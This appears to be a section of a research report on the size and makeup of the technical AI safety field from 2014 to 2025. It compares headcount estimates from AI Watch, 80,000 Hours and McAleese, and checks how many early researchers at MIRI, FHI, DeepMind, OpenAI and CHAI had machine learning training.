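80,000 Hours used AI Watch for its 2022 estimate despite these gaps. Hilton arrived at about 300 people and thought that two thirds of them, or 200, did technical research, while the rest did strategy, policy or advocacy. He spent three or four hours on the estimate, and his 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 to about 1,500. He wrote that the figure could be too low if AI Watch was missing data on some organisations, or too high if it counted people twice or included people who had left. He wasn't sure whether to include an AI safety organisation's operations staff, but thought that such questions mattered much less than the errors in the data.

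Todd also used the number 300 that year, but for technical researchers alone, so the two estimates differ by half in the size of the technical field. In a comment on McAleese's post, he said that his figure was more likely to be too high than too low. He added that his earlier Twitter thread, which gave 30 researchers for 2017 and 100 for 2022, had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth.

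In November 2022 a reader using the name jskatt criticised Todd's and Hilton's texts for relying on AI Watch, which "seemed very bad". The database lacked several active researchers, including Mark Xu, John Wentworth and Quintin Pope, many of whom were mentors in a training programme for the field. As far as jskatt could tell, it also lacked whole organisations, such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. Todd's text had other sources too, but AI Watch was the only one jskatt could find for Hilton's, and nobody replied in the thread.

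The criticism is fair. By the 2024 version, Rice had added the Alignment Research Center, but Leike's entry still didn't include OpenAI, where he had become head of alignment in 2021. Most of jskatt's examples concern the period after 2019, since the missing organisations were mostly founded in 2021 and 2022, but the earlier years have gaps too. Catherine Olsson's entry lists OpenAI and Anthropic, a later AI company, but omits her time at Google Brain, so a count from AI Watch would miss the one borderline case at Google Brain in 2018.

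The same reader also wanted to know the source of a claim that AI Watch had found "160 notable researchers". It may have come from the site's table of people with positions at two or more organisations, which had 199 names by June 2024 and may have had about 160 in 2022. If so, the number isn't a count of researchers, because the table includes Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

### From 300 to 400

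80,000 Hours replaced its estimate on 19 December 2022, a month after that criticism. Hilton explained the new figure of 400 in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, published the following January. This time AI Watch was one of three sources. Hilton looked at how many staff and researchers the database listed for each organisation, both in total and in 2022, and judged how many FTEs worked directly on the worst risks. He then adapted Leech's estimate, which includes a share of ordinary academic computer science, and McAleese's count by organisation.

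| Source | Technical FTE, mean (90% interval) | Strategy and governance FTE, mean (90% interval) | Sum of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three values and takes the cube root. This gives a very high value less influence than an ordinary average would:

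Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

Strategy and governance: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The sum is 419 people, which Hilton rounded to 400, and about three quarters of them did technical work. His 90% interval for the total was 200 to 1,000. He compared the numbers of staff and researchers in AI Watch to estimate that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but the interval for that figure, 2 to 2,357, is too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

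AI Watch and McAleese's count give almost the same total, 347 and 348, but the share of those people doing technical work is 56% in AI Watch and 77% in McAleese's count. Such a difference is to be expected, because AI Watch lists a subject for fewer than 2% of its positions and Hilton had to judge the split himself.

Hilton called the rise from 300 to 400 an improved estimate of the same field, so it was not growth either. AI Watch's technical count had barely changed, from 200 to 196. The increase in technical researchers came from the two new sources, mainly Leech's. Without Leech's figure, the geometric mean of the other two is 229. Most of Leech's academics had other main jobs, so 229 is closer than 312 to the 2022 figure this report's counting rule would give.

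## Estimates worked backwards from 2022 and 2025

Hilton used McAleese's 2022 count only for the size of the field in that year. McAleese also worked backwards from it to estimate earlier years, and in 2025 he did the same with a longer list of organisations. These appear to be the only year-by-year estimates of technical researchers that cover all of 2014 to 2019. For 2016, the 2022 post gives about 25 people and the 2025 post gives 108.

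For both estimates, McAleese took each organisation's recent size and founding year and used a simple rule to fill in the years between. He didn't look up how many people worked at each organisation in 2016.

### Two rules for filling in the past

In the 2022 post, every organisation grows in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its size in 2022:

researchers in year *t* = size in 2022 × (*t* − founding year) / (2022 − founding year)

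For example, the table lists 30 researchers at CHAI, which was founded in 2016. The estimate therefore adds five a year, from none in 2016 to 10 in 2018 and 15 in 2019.

In the 2025 post, McAleese gave each organisation its latest size in every year from its founding until it closed. CHAI has 10 FTE in that table, so it has 10 in 2016 and 10 in every later year. He published the yearly totals only as graphs, but he also published the sizes and dates behind them, which give these totals:

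| Year | 2022 post, rising from zero | 2025 post, constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19 | 56 |
| 2015 | 22 | 56 |
| 2016 | 25 | 108 |
| 2017 | 39 | 110 |
| 2018 | 54 | 134 |
| 2019 | 80 | 134 |

McAleese revised both posts after readers commented. One reader noticed that the 2025 table listed Apart Research, a safety organisation, twice. The corrected rows add up to 629 FTE, though the table still gives the total as 645. The error doesn't affect estimates for the years before 2020, because Apart Research was founded in 2022.

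The revisions to the 2022 post affect these estimates slightly. McAleese cut MIRI from 15 researchers to 10 and CHAI from 30 to 25. For the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical safety work, he replaced a rough figure of 50 with about 80 independent researchers, students and others whom he had checked individually. But he left the old sizes in the table of founding dates. With the new sizes, the total would be 22 instead of 25 in 2016, and 81 instead of 80 in 2019.

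Someone who reads a single year off the 2022 graph may get a different number again, because McAleese drew a smooth curve through the points. The curve grows by about 28% a year and reaches about 200 in 2022. Six years earlier, that gives:

200 / 1.28^6 ≈ 45

This is nearly twice the 25 that the table gives for 2016, though both are under 50.

If each organisation's size is held constant, the total can rise only when a new organisation appears. It almost doubles between 2015 and 2016 because five groups have 2016 as their founding date, and it doesn't change in 2019, even though MIRI alone added several researchers that year.

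### DeepMind in 2016

The 2022 table has 20 safety researchers at DeepMind and a founding date of 2012, so the figure for 2016 is:

20 × (2016 − 2012) / (2022 − 2012) = 8

The 2025 table lists DeepMind with 30 FTE and a founding date of 2010, which implies 30 safety researchers there both in 2010, when the company started, and in 2016. Farquhar's figure at the time was 3 to 4 FTE. The 2022 estimate is therefore too high by a factor of at least two, and the 2025 estimate by a factor of seven to ten.

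The starting date causes more of the error here than the assumption of straight-line growth. Both tables start DeepMind's safety work years too early, since Farquhar knew of only one safety researcher there before the 2016 hires. A line starting from zero in 2015 would give 20 × 1/7, or about 3, for 2016, which is close to what Farquhar reported.

The estimates for MIRI are harder to correct. It had three technical researchers at the end of 2014 and between 17 and 19 at the end of 2019. The rising line gives about 10 and 13 for those two years, and the constant size gives 10 for both. If McAleese's later figures are right, MIRI had shrunk again by 2022, and a line that only rises can't fit that decline. He acknowledged a similar weakness, writing that a linear model would be inaccurate for organisations that grow rapidly and then level off.

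### Groups that didn't exist yet

The two estimates for 2016 break down as follows, beside what staff records support for the end of that year:

| Group | Rising from zero | Constant size | Staff records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10.9 | 10 | 7–8 |
| FHI | 6.5 | 10 | 2–3 |
| DeepMind | 8 | 30 | 3–4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 15 | 1–2 |
| CHAI | 0 | 10 | 1–2 |
| David Krueger's group | 0 | 15 | Not yet formed |
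| Jacob Steinhardt's group | 0 | 9 | Not yet formed |
| Truthful AI | Not in table | 3 | Evans was at FHI |
| GoodAI | Not in table | 5 | No headcount |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Not in table | 1 | No headcount |
| Total | 25 | 108 | |

Krueger and Steinhardt later led university groups, but in 2016 they were still doctoral students. At most, those two people belong in the count for that year, but the 2025 post has 24. In a footnote to the 2022 post, McAleese called the groups' founding dates rough guesses and said the model was fairly robust to them. That was true of the 2022 model, in which a group founded in 2016 adds nobody until 2017. He kept the same dates in 2025, but the new rule made them matter a great deal.

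Truthful AI is Owain Evans's research group. He worked at FHI in 2016, so a full count of FHI's technical staff would already include him. Removing these three groups reduces the total from 108 to 81. Using the highest staff figures for DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI (four, two and two) reduces it further to 34, even with MIRI and FHI left at 10 each.

The other total, 25, is plausible for 2016, but only because its errors partly cancel. It includes 10 to 13 too many people at MIRI, FHI and DeepMind combined, but leaves out everyone at OpenAI and CHAI and the university researchers funded by Future of Life Institute grants.

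The rising line fits the evidence better in 2018. Its total of 54 is close to the estimate of 46 to 50 for September of that year, which is based on Mindermann's list and MIRI's own figures. Its figure of 10 for CHAI is within Filan's estimate of 8 to 11.

The jump from 54 to 80 in 2019 is less convincing. Nearly half of it comes from the Alignment Forum, which McAleese dated to 2018. His rule counts the 50 people who posted there and didn't work at a listed organisation as zero in 2018 and 12.5 in 2019. But some of them may have been doing safety research for years before the forum existed, and others may have started well after 2019. One reader also objected that the forum's row counted people twice, since several of its leading authors worked at MIRI, DeepMind or other organisations in the table. McAleese drew up his new list of 80 in response to this objection.

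### "At most 30" in 2015

A reader called Daniel, who remembered the field in 2015, told McAleese that the 2025 post's figure for that year seemed too high. Daniel would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing what he then thought of as research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure, which he gave as about 50, was too high, and said this was because he had assumed that each organisation stayed the same size. He gave the example of DeepMind, which accounts for 30 of the 56 people in the table for 2015. He suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation at one FTE and have it grow linearly, which is almost what he had done in 2022.

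Daniel's number is a guess about a period ten years earlier, but it fits the headcounts well. MIRI had six or seven technical researchers at the end of 2015, and FHI had about 18 staff in total. DeepMind had at most one safety researcher, and Berkeley and Stanford had perhaps three doctoral students. That makes 27 to 29 people, even counting FHI's support staff and its researchers on other subjects. The total omits strategists at other organisations, so a few more people might fit Daniel's description.

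Most of the 18 people at FHI did no technical work, so the number of technical researchers in 2015 was probably well below 30. The rising line's estimate of 22 for that year looks consistent with this, but it includes six people at DeepMind and about ten at MIRI, and both figures are too high.

### The argument that McAleese undercounted

Another reader of the 2025 post drew the opposite lesson from the change between the two series. The reader noticed that McAleese now estimated more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, up from fewer than 50 in the earlier post, and that he consistently revised past years upward. One explanation would be that he keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years. If so, he must also be missing people in the field now, and the reader calculated from the past revisions that the 2025 total might be too low by 50% to 100%.

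McAleese attributed the increase to including more organisations and changing the rule for filling in earlier years. To show how much each change matters, the table below gives each list of organisations under both rules. The rising line for the 2025 list reaches full size in 2025.

| List of organisations | 2016, rising | 2016, constant | 2019, rising | 2019, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 list | 25 | 110 | 80 | 160 |
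| 2025 list | 25 | 108 | 57 | 134 |

For 2016, the two lists give nearly the same number under either rule, so the new rule accounts for the whole increase. For 2019, the newer list gives a lower number than the older one under both rules. The upward revisions didn't come from finding more people, so they can't show how many people McAleese is missing today.

The 2025 list includes 35 FTE at organisations that supposedly existed before 2020 but were missing from the 2022 table of founding dates. Twenty of them are at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which he dated to 2018. They account for most of the 2018 rise from 110 to 134 in the constant-size series, which gives every group its 2025 size from the day it was founded. But he also reduced CHAI from 30 people to 10 and dropped the 50 from the Alignment Forum, and these cuts outweighed the additions.

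The cuts are a better reason to suspect an undercount in 2025. The newer list drops almost all independent researchers, and only Yampolskiy and Stephen Byrnes have their own rows. McAleese also conceded that many staff at the large companies might work on safety some of the time, but he counted only teams that did so full-time. Other readers thought his company figures were low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people instead of 30.

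Even if the figures for 2025 are too low, those for 2014 to 2019 may not be. If McAleese changed DeepMind's 30 to 40, the constant-size rule would add ten safety researchers there in every year back to 2010. That might improve the estimate for 2025, but the estimate for 2016 would be ten times the highest figure reported at the time.

### The field in 2025

McAleese estimates that 67 active organisations had 604 technical FTE in 2025, a total he rounds to 600. The largest group is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. About four fifths of the 604 work at organisations founded in 2020 or later.

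McAleese's 2022 curve would have reached 484 in 2025, about 20% below the new count of 604. He calls 604 the "true value", though it is a sum of guesses. The comparison tests how well the curve predicted growth after 2022, so it can't show whether the curve was right for earlier years.

No one seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Todd, replying to a reader of his newsletter, was "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but that they were unpublished. He didn't say whether his estimate included part-time workers or people in non-technical jobs, so it can't be compared directly with McAleese's 604.

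## How many had machine learning training

None of the counts and estimates so far includes what the researchers had studied, and nobody seems to have published a figure for how many had machine learning training. Rice's *AI Watch* lists employers and job titles but not degrees. The results below therefore rely on biographies. MIRI usually gave its recruits' degrees and previous jobs when it announced them, while the companies rarely did, so the results are much more reliable for MIRI than for DeepMind or OpenAI.

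### Two tests

A person passes the doctorate test if they have, or are working towards, a doctorate in machine learning or a close field. They pass the research test if they have published machine learning research or done it as a paid job. People often pass only one of the two. Daniel Ziegler, for instance, dropped out of his doctorate and then built machine learning prototypes at OpenAI, so he passes only the research test.

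The doctorate test depends more on the subject of the thesis than on the department, so a doctorate in mathematics or physics counts only if the thesis was about machine learning. MIRI hired the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant in 2015. Critch passes because his thesis applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models. Garrabrant doesn't, because his doctorate was in enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements.

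Statistics counts as a close field because it is also about drawing conclusions from data. Theoretical computer science doesn't count, apart from learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from examples and how many it needs. Other branches of AI don't count either, which excludes Abram Demski. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, his doctoral research was on cognitive architectures (designs for a complete artificial mind).

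A person passes the research test if they helped to develop machine learning methods. Sam Eisenstat passes because, before joining MIRI, he worked at Google on automatically building deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers (MIRI 2017). Edward Kmett fails. MIRI (2018) credited him with maintaining software for automatic differentiation, a calculation that deep learning relies on, but the software is a general tool that financial analysts also use. Ben Weinstein-Raun is a less clear case. He had been a software engineer on the planning and prediction teams at Cruise Automation, a self-driving car company. That job may well have involved machine learning, but MIRI didn't mention any, so he fails this test.

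Safety research on learning systems also counts towards the research test. Someone who joined DeepMind to do such research would pass by the end of the year even with no earlier experience. The test therefore measures the experience people had by a given date, which may be much more than they had when they entered the field.

### Paul Christiano and Jan Leike

Christiano started in mathematics. By Wiblin's account, he moved to Berkeley to learn more about safety research, worked on learning theory and wrote about AI safety independently before OpenAI offered him a job. His doctorate counts as machine learning training under the rule above. Someone who classed learning theory as theoretical computer science could reasonably exclude it, since a learning theorist can prove how many examples a program needs without ever training one.

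The research test is easier to apply to Christiano from June 2017, when he, Leike and others published their paper on learning from human preferences. Before that, the answer again depends on whether learning theory counts as machine learning. He could pass both tests or neither at the end of 2014, and he passes at least one at the end of 2018.

Whether Leike counts depends on how much practical experience "training" implies. According to FHI, he wrote his dissertation on general reinforcement learning under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and "general" means the theory assumes very little about the program's surroundings.

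One of his papers, written with Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Laurent Orseau, was about Thompson sampling. In this method, a program starts with many hypotheses about how its environment works and gives each one a probability. It draws one at random, favouring the more likely ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then it adjusts the probabilities based on what happened and draws again. The paper proves that in the long run the program does as well, on average, as if it had known its environment from the start.

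This is a theorem about idealised programs, and proving it doesn't require training a neural network. But reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning by any usual definition, and the paper won the student prize at a conference on uncertainty in AI. At FHI he worked on what a program should do when its rewards become rare or stop because nobody is supervising it. He passes both tests, though if the rule required practical experience, his status would be uncertain until the 2017 paper.

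### The end of 2014

MIRI's three technical researchers at the end of 2014 all fail both tests. MIRI describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who works in mathematical logic, and lists no degree. Benja Fallenstein had a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Vienna, and Nate Soares had been a software engineer at Google. Stuart Armstrong at FHI had an Oxford doctorate in mathematics. His known technical work that year was the report on corrigibility, which wasn't machine learning research, so he fails too. (It isn't certain that technical safety was his main job.)

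Daniel Dewey, later of Open Philanthropy, is a possible fifth. The paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark lists him as a research fellow on machine superintelligence at FHI. That title could cover technical work or strategy, and the paper doesn't give his degree, so it is unclear whether he did technical work or had machine learning training.

None of the four people with a known background had machine learning training. Counting Christiano, then a doctoral student, would make the share one in five, but there is no clear evidence that he already worked mainly on safety in 2014.

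### The end of 2018

*2018 Update* (Soares 2018) named four dedicated teams working on technical AI safety: MIRI, CHAI, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The sample for the end of 2018 is 24 people from those teams, plus Armstrong and Owain Evans, on the assumption that both were still at FHI. It leaves out Google Brain because Catherine Olsson's work there is a borderline case of safety research, though she would pass the research test.

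James Payor, a new name on the list, came to MIRI from a software start-up after studying mathematics and computer science at MIT, according to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI announced his arrival after the fundraising appeal used for its staff total that year, so he probably raises the total from 11–14 to 12–15.

| Person | Background or work | Doctorate test | Research test |
|---|---|---|---|
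| **MIRI** | | | |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Decision theory, logic | No | No |
| Benja Fallenstein | Bachelor's in mathematics | No | No |
| Scott Garrabrant | Doctorate in combinatorics | No | No |
| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics, deep learning at Google | No | Yes |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | On leave from a doctorate in logic | No | No |
| Abram Demski | Doctoral research on cognitive architectures | No | No |
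| Jesse Liptrap | Doctorate in mathematics, Google engineer | No | No |
| Nick Tarleton | Computer and decision science, search start-up | No | No |
| Buck Shlegeris | Computer science, PayPal engineer | No | No |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | Computer engineering, self-driving cars | No | No |
| Edward Kmett | Programming languages | Unknown | No |
| James Payor | Mathematics and computer science | No | No |
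| **FHI** | | | |
| Stuart Armstrong | Doctorate in mathematics | No | Yes |
| Owain Evans | Learning people's preferences from data | Unknown | Yes |
| **DeepMind** | | | |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Safety research at DeepMind | Unknown | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate in reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Pedro Ortega | Safety research at DeepMind | Unknown | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Paul Christiano | Doctorate in learning theory | Yes | Yes |
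| Chris Olah | Interpretability research | Unknown | Yes |
| Ludwig Schubert | Interpretability research | Unknown | Yes |
| Daniel Ziegler | Unfinished doctorate, engineer | No | Yes |
| **CHAI** | | | |
| Andrew Critch | Mathematics doctorate on machine learning models | Yes | Unknown |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral research on inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Filan | Doctoral student | Unknown | Unknown |
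| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student, formerly in programming languages | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" means only that the announcements, interviews and papers used here don't show whether the person had machine learning training. A fuller search of CVs and theses would probably resolve most of these cases. Shah and Gleave, for example, wrote a paper with Hadfield-Menell and Mindermann in 2018 and would very likely pass the research test. Evans passes because, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, his Future of Life Institute grant was for developing learning algorithms.

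| Date and test | Pass | Fail | Unknown | People named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, doctorate | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2014, research | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2018, doctorate | 4 | 13 | 9 | 26 |
| 2018, research | 11 | 11 | 4 | 26 |

Among people whose result is known, 24% passed the doctorate test in 2018 and 50% passed the research test. Both percentages are probably too low for the whole field, because MIRI is overrepresented. It accounts for 12 of the 26 names but only about a quarter of the field, which totals 49 when those 12 are added to the 37 full-time researchers Mindermann counted outside MIRI.

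Outside MIRI, ten of the 14 people in the sample pass the research test and the other four are unknown. If Mindermann's 37 resembled those 14, the share of the field that passed would be:

If every unknown fails: (37 × 10/14 + 1) / 49 ≈ 56%

If every unknown passes: (37 + 1) / 49 ≈ 78%

The same calculation for the doctorate test gives a range of 22% to 67%, which is too wide to be of much use. Even the 56% may be a little high, since people with machine learning papers or jobs at machine learning companies are the easiest to find. The sample would miss, for example, a university student who spent 2018 proving theorems about decision theory.

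### What people said at the time

In August 2015, GiveWell wrote that the risks from advanced AI received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with "substantial expertise in machine learning". GiveWell called its review shallow and didn't count the researchers. But its main advisers were Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who knew both machine learning and the small group working on safety.

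The biographies support the judgement. None of the four people checked for the end of 2014 had the training, and MIRI had only just begun to hire people with some of it. Patrick LaVictoire, who arrived in March 2015, had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked on applied machine learning at the search start-up Quixey. Jessica Taylor, who started in August, had studied machine learning for her master's degree at Stanford. They made up half of MIRI's four-person research team when GiveWell published its review. But neither passes the doctorate test, and "substantial expertise" suggests more than a master's degree or a job applying known methods.

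Many experts had expressed interest by then, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, who had signed an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. GiveWell wasn't sure how many of the signatories meant to endorse work on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Its description covered only the people who did the work, so signing the letter was not enough to be included.

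Mindermann described his 2018 list as mostly "at least PhD level". This is sometimes the nearest thing to a figure on training, but it doesn't specify the subject people studied, so even a list made up entirely of people with doctorates could include nobody who had trained a neural network. Armstrong's doctorate in mathematics would fit Mindermann's description but fails the doctorate test used here. Ziegler had no doctorate but did machine learning research every day.

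### Newcomers, converts and leavers

Most of the change between 2014 and 2018 came from new people. The 2014 sample includes none of the four people who pass the doctorate test in 2018 and only one of the 11 who pass the research test. Christiano might not count as new, since he was already writing about AI safety as a student.

Armstrong is the only clear case of an existing researcher who acquired a record of machine learning work. After 2014 he wrote with Orseau about interrupting learning systems, and with Mindermann about inferring the preferences of irrational agents, in a paper announced in MIRI's newsletter. Both works are theoretical, so a strict reader might not count them. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein were still doing technical research in 2018 but met neither test. Soares had moved into management.

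Other people learned some machine learning before they became full-time safety researchers. Marcello Herreshoff, one of MIRI's earliest collaborators, had a mathematics degree and gained a background in machine learning during five years as an engineer at Google. MIRI announced in March 2017 that it had hired him but didn't name him among the recruits in its review of that year, so he isn't in the 2018 sample. In 2018 MIRI also received $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to support technically skilled people for three to six months while they retrained for AI safety, and it had made two grants by September. A few months of study wouldn't be enough to pass either test, though it could be very useful to a good programmer.

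Departures also mattered, at least at MIRI. At the end of 2016, its seven researchers included Critch, LaVictoire and Taylor, who all had some background in machine learning. By the end of 2018, Critch was at CHAI and the other two had probably left. Of the 12 people MIRI employed then, only Eisenstat passes a test for machine learning training.

MIRI's recruitment in those years helps explain this. In its appeal at the end of 2017, MIRI wanted software engineers, "particularly ones with machine learning experience" (MIRI 2017). A year later, Soares told applicants that they didn't need a "PhD, explicit ML background, or even prior research experience". The field gained machine learning training mainly because the companies and CHAI grew, while MIRI was growing without requiring it.

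### From training to experiments

The field may have neglected experiments in its early years partly because so few people knew how to run them. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* found that MIRI's 2014 research agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning, when none of MIRI's researchers had a background in it. When GiveWell consulted Amodei and Steinhardt, they suggested quite different topics that researchers could test on existing programs, such as teaching systems to recognise when they are likely to be wrong and keeping them reliable when conditions change. A year later, both men helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

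MIRI's machine learning programme also seems to have depended on a few people. Rice links it to Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and Yudkowsky, all of whom except Yudkowsky have a background in machine learning. The programme lost its researchers in 2017, while MIRI's mathematical agenda continued.

MIRI's choice of research may instead have determined whom it hired. It recruited Fallenstein after she had attended four of its workshops, and Soares after he had worked through much of its reading list and shown at a workshop that he could contribute. Both routes favoured people who already liked its kind of mathematics. Soares also defended the choice for a reason unrelated to anyone's skills, arguing that even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave advanced AI built on similar principles too opaque to align. A researcher with a machine learning doctorate could have chosen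 to work on logic for the same reason.

Eisenstat similarly moved from deep learning at Google to the foundations of reasoning at MIRI. Leike had a doctorate in a branch of machine learning, but his prize-winning paper was a proof. Ziegler, who had no doctorate, ran experiments as his job. The share of people with machine learning training is therefore weak evidence of how much experimental work the field did. The research agendas are better evidence, and they show that experiments on machine learning systems were neglected in 2014.

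In 2018, Soares wrote that MIRI's new research involved building software to test its researchers' intuitions, and that one aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. He didn't expect the results to classify images any time soon. Several of MIRI's engineers could therefore be counted as doing experimental safety work that year, though probably none of them were experimenting on neural networks.
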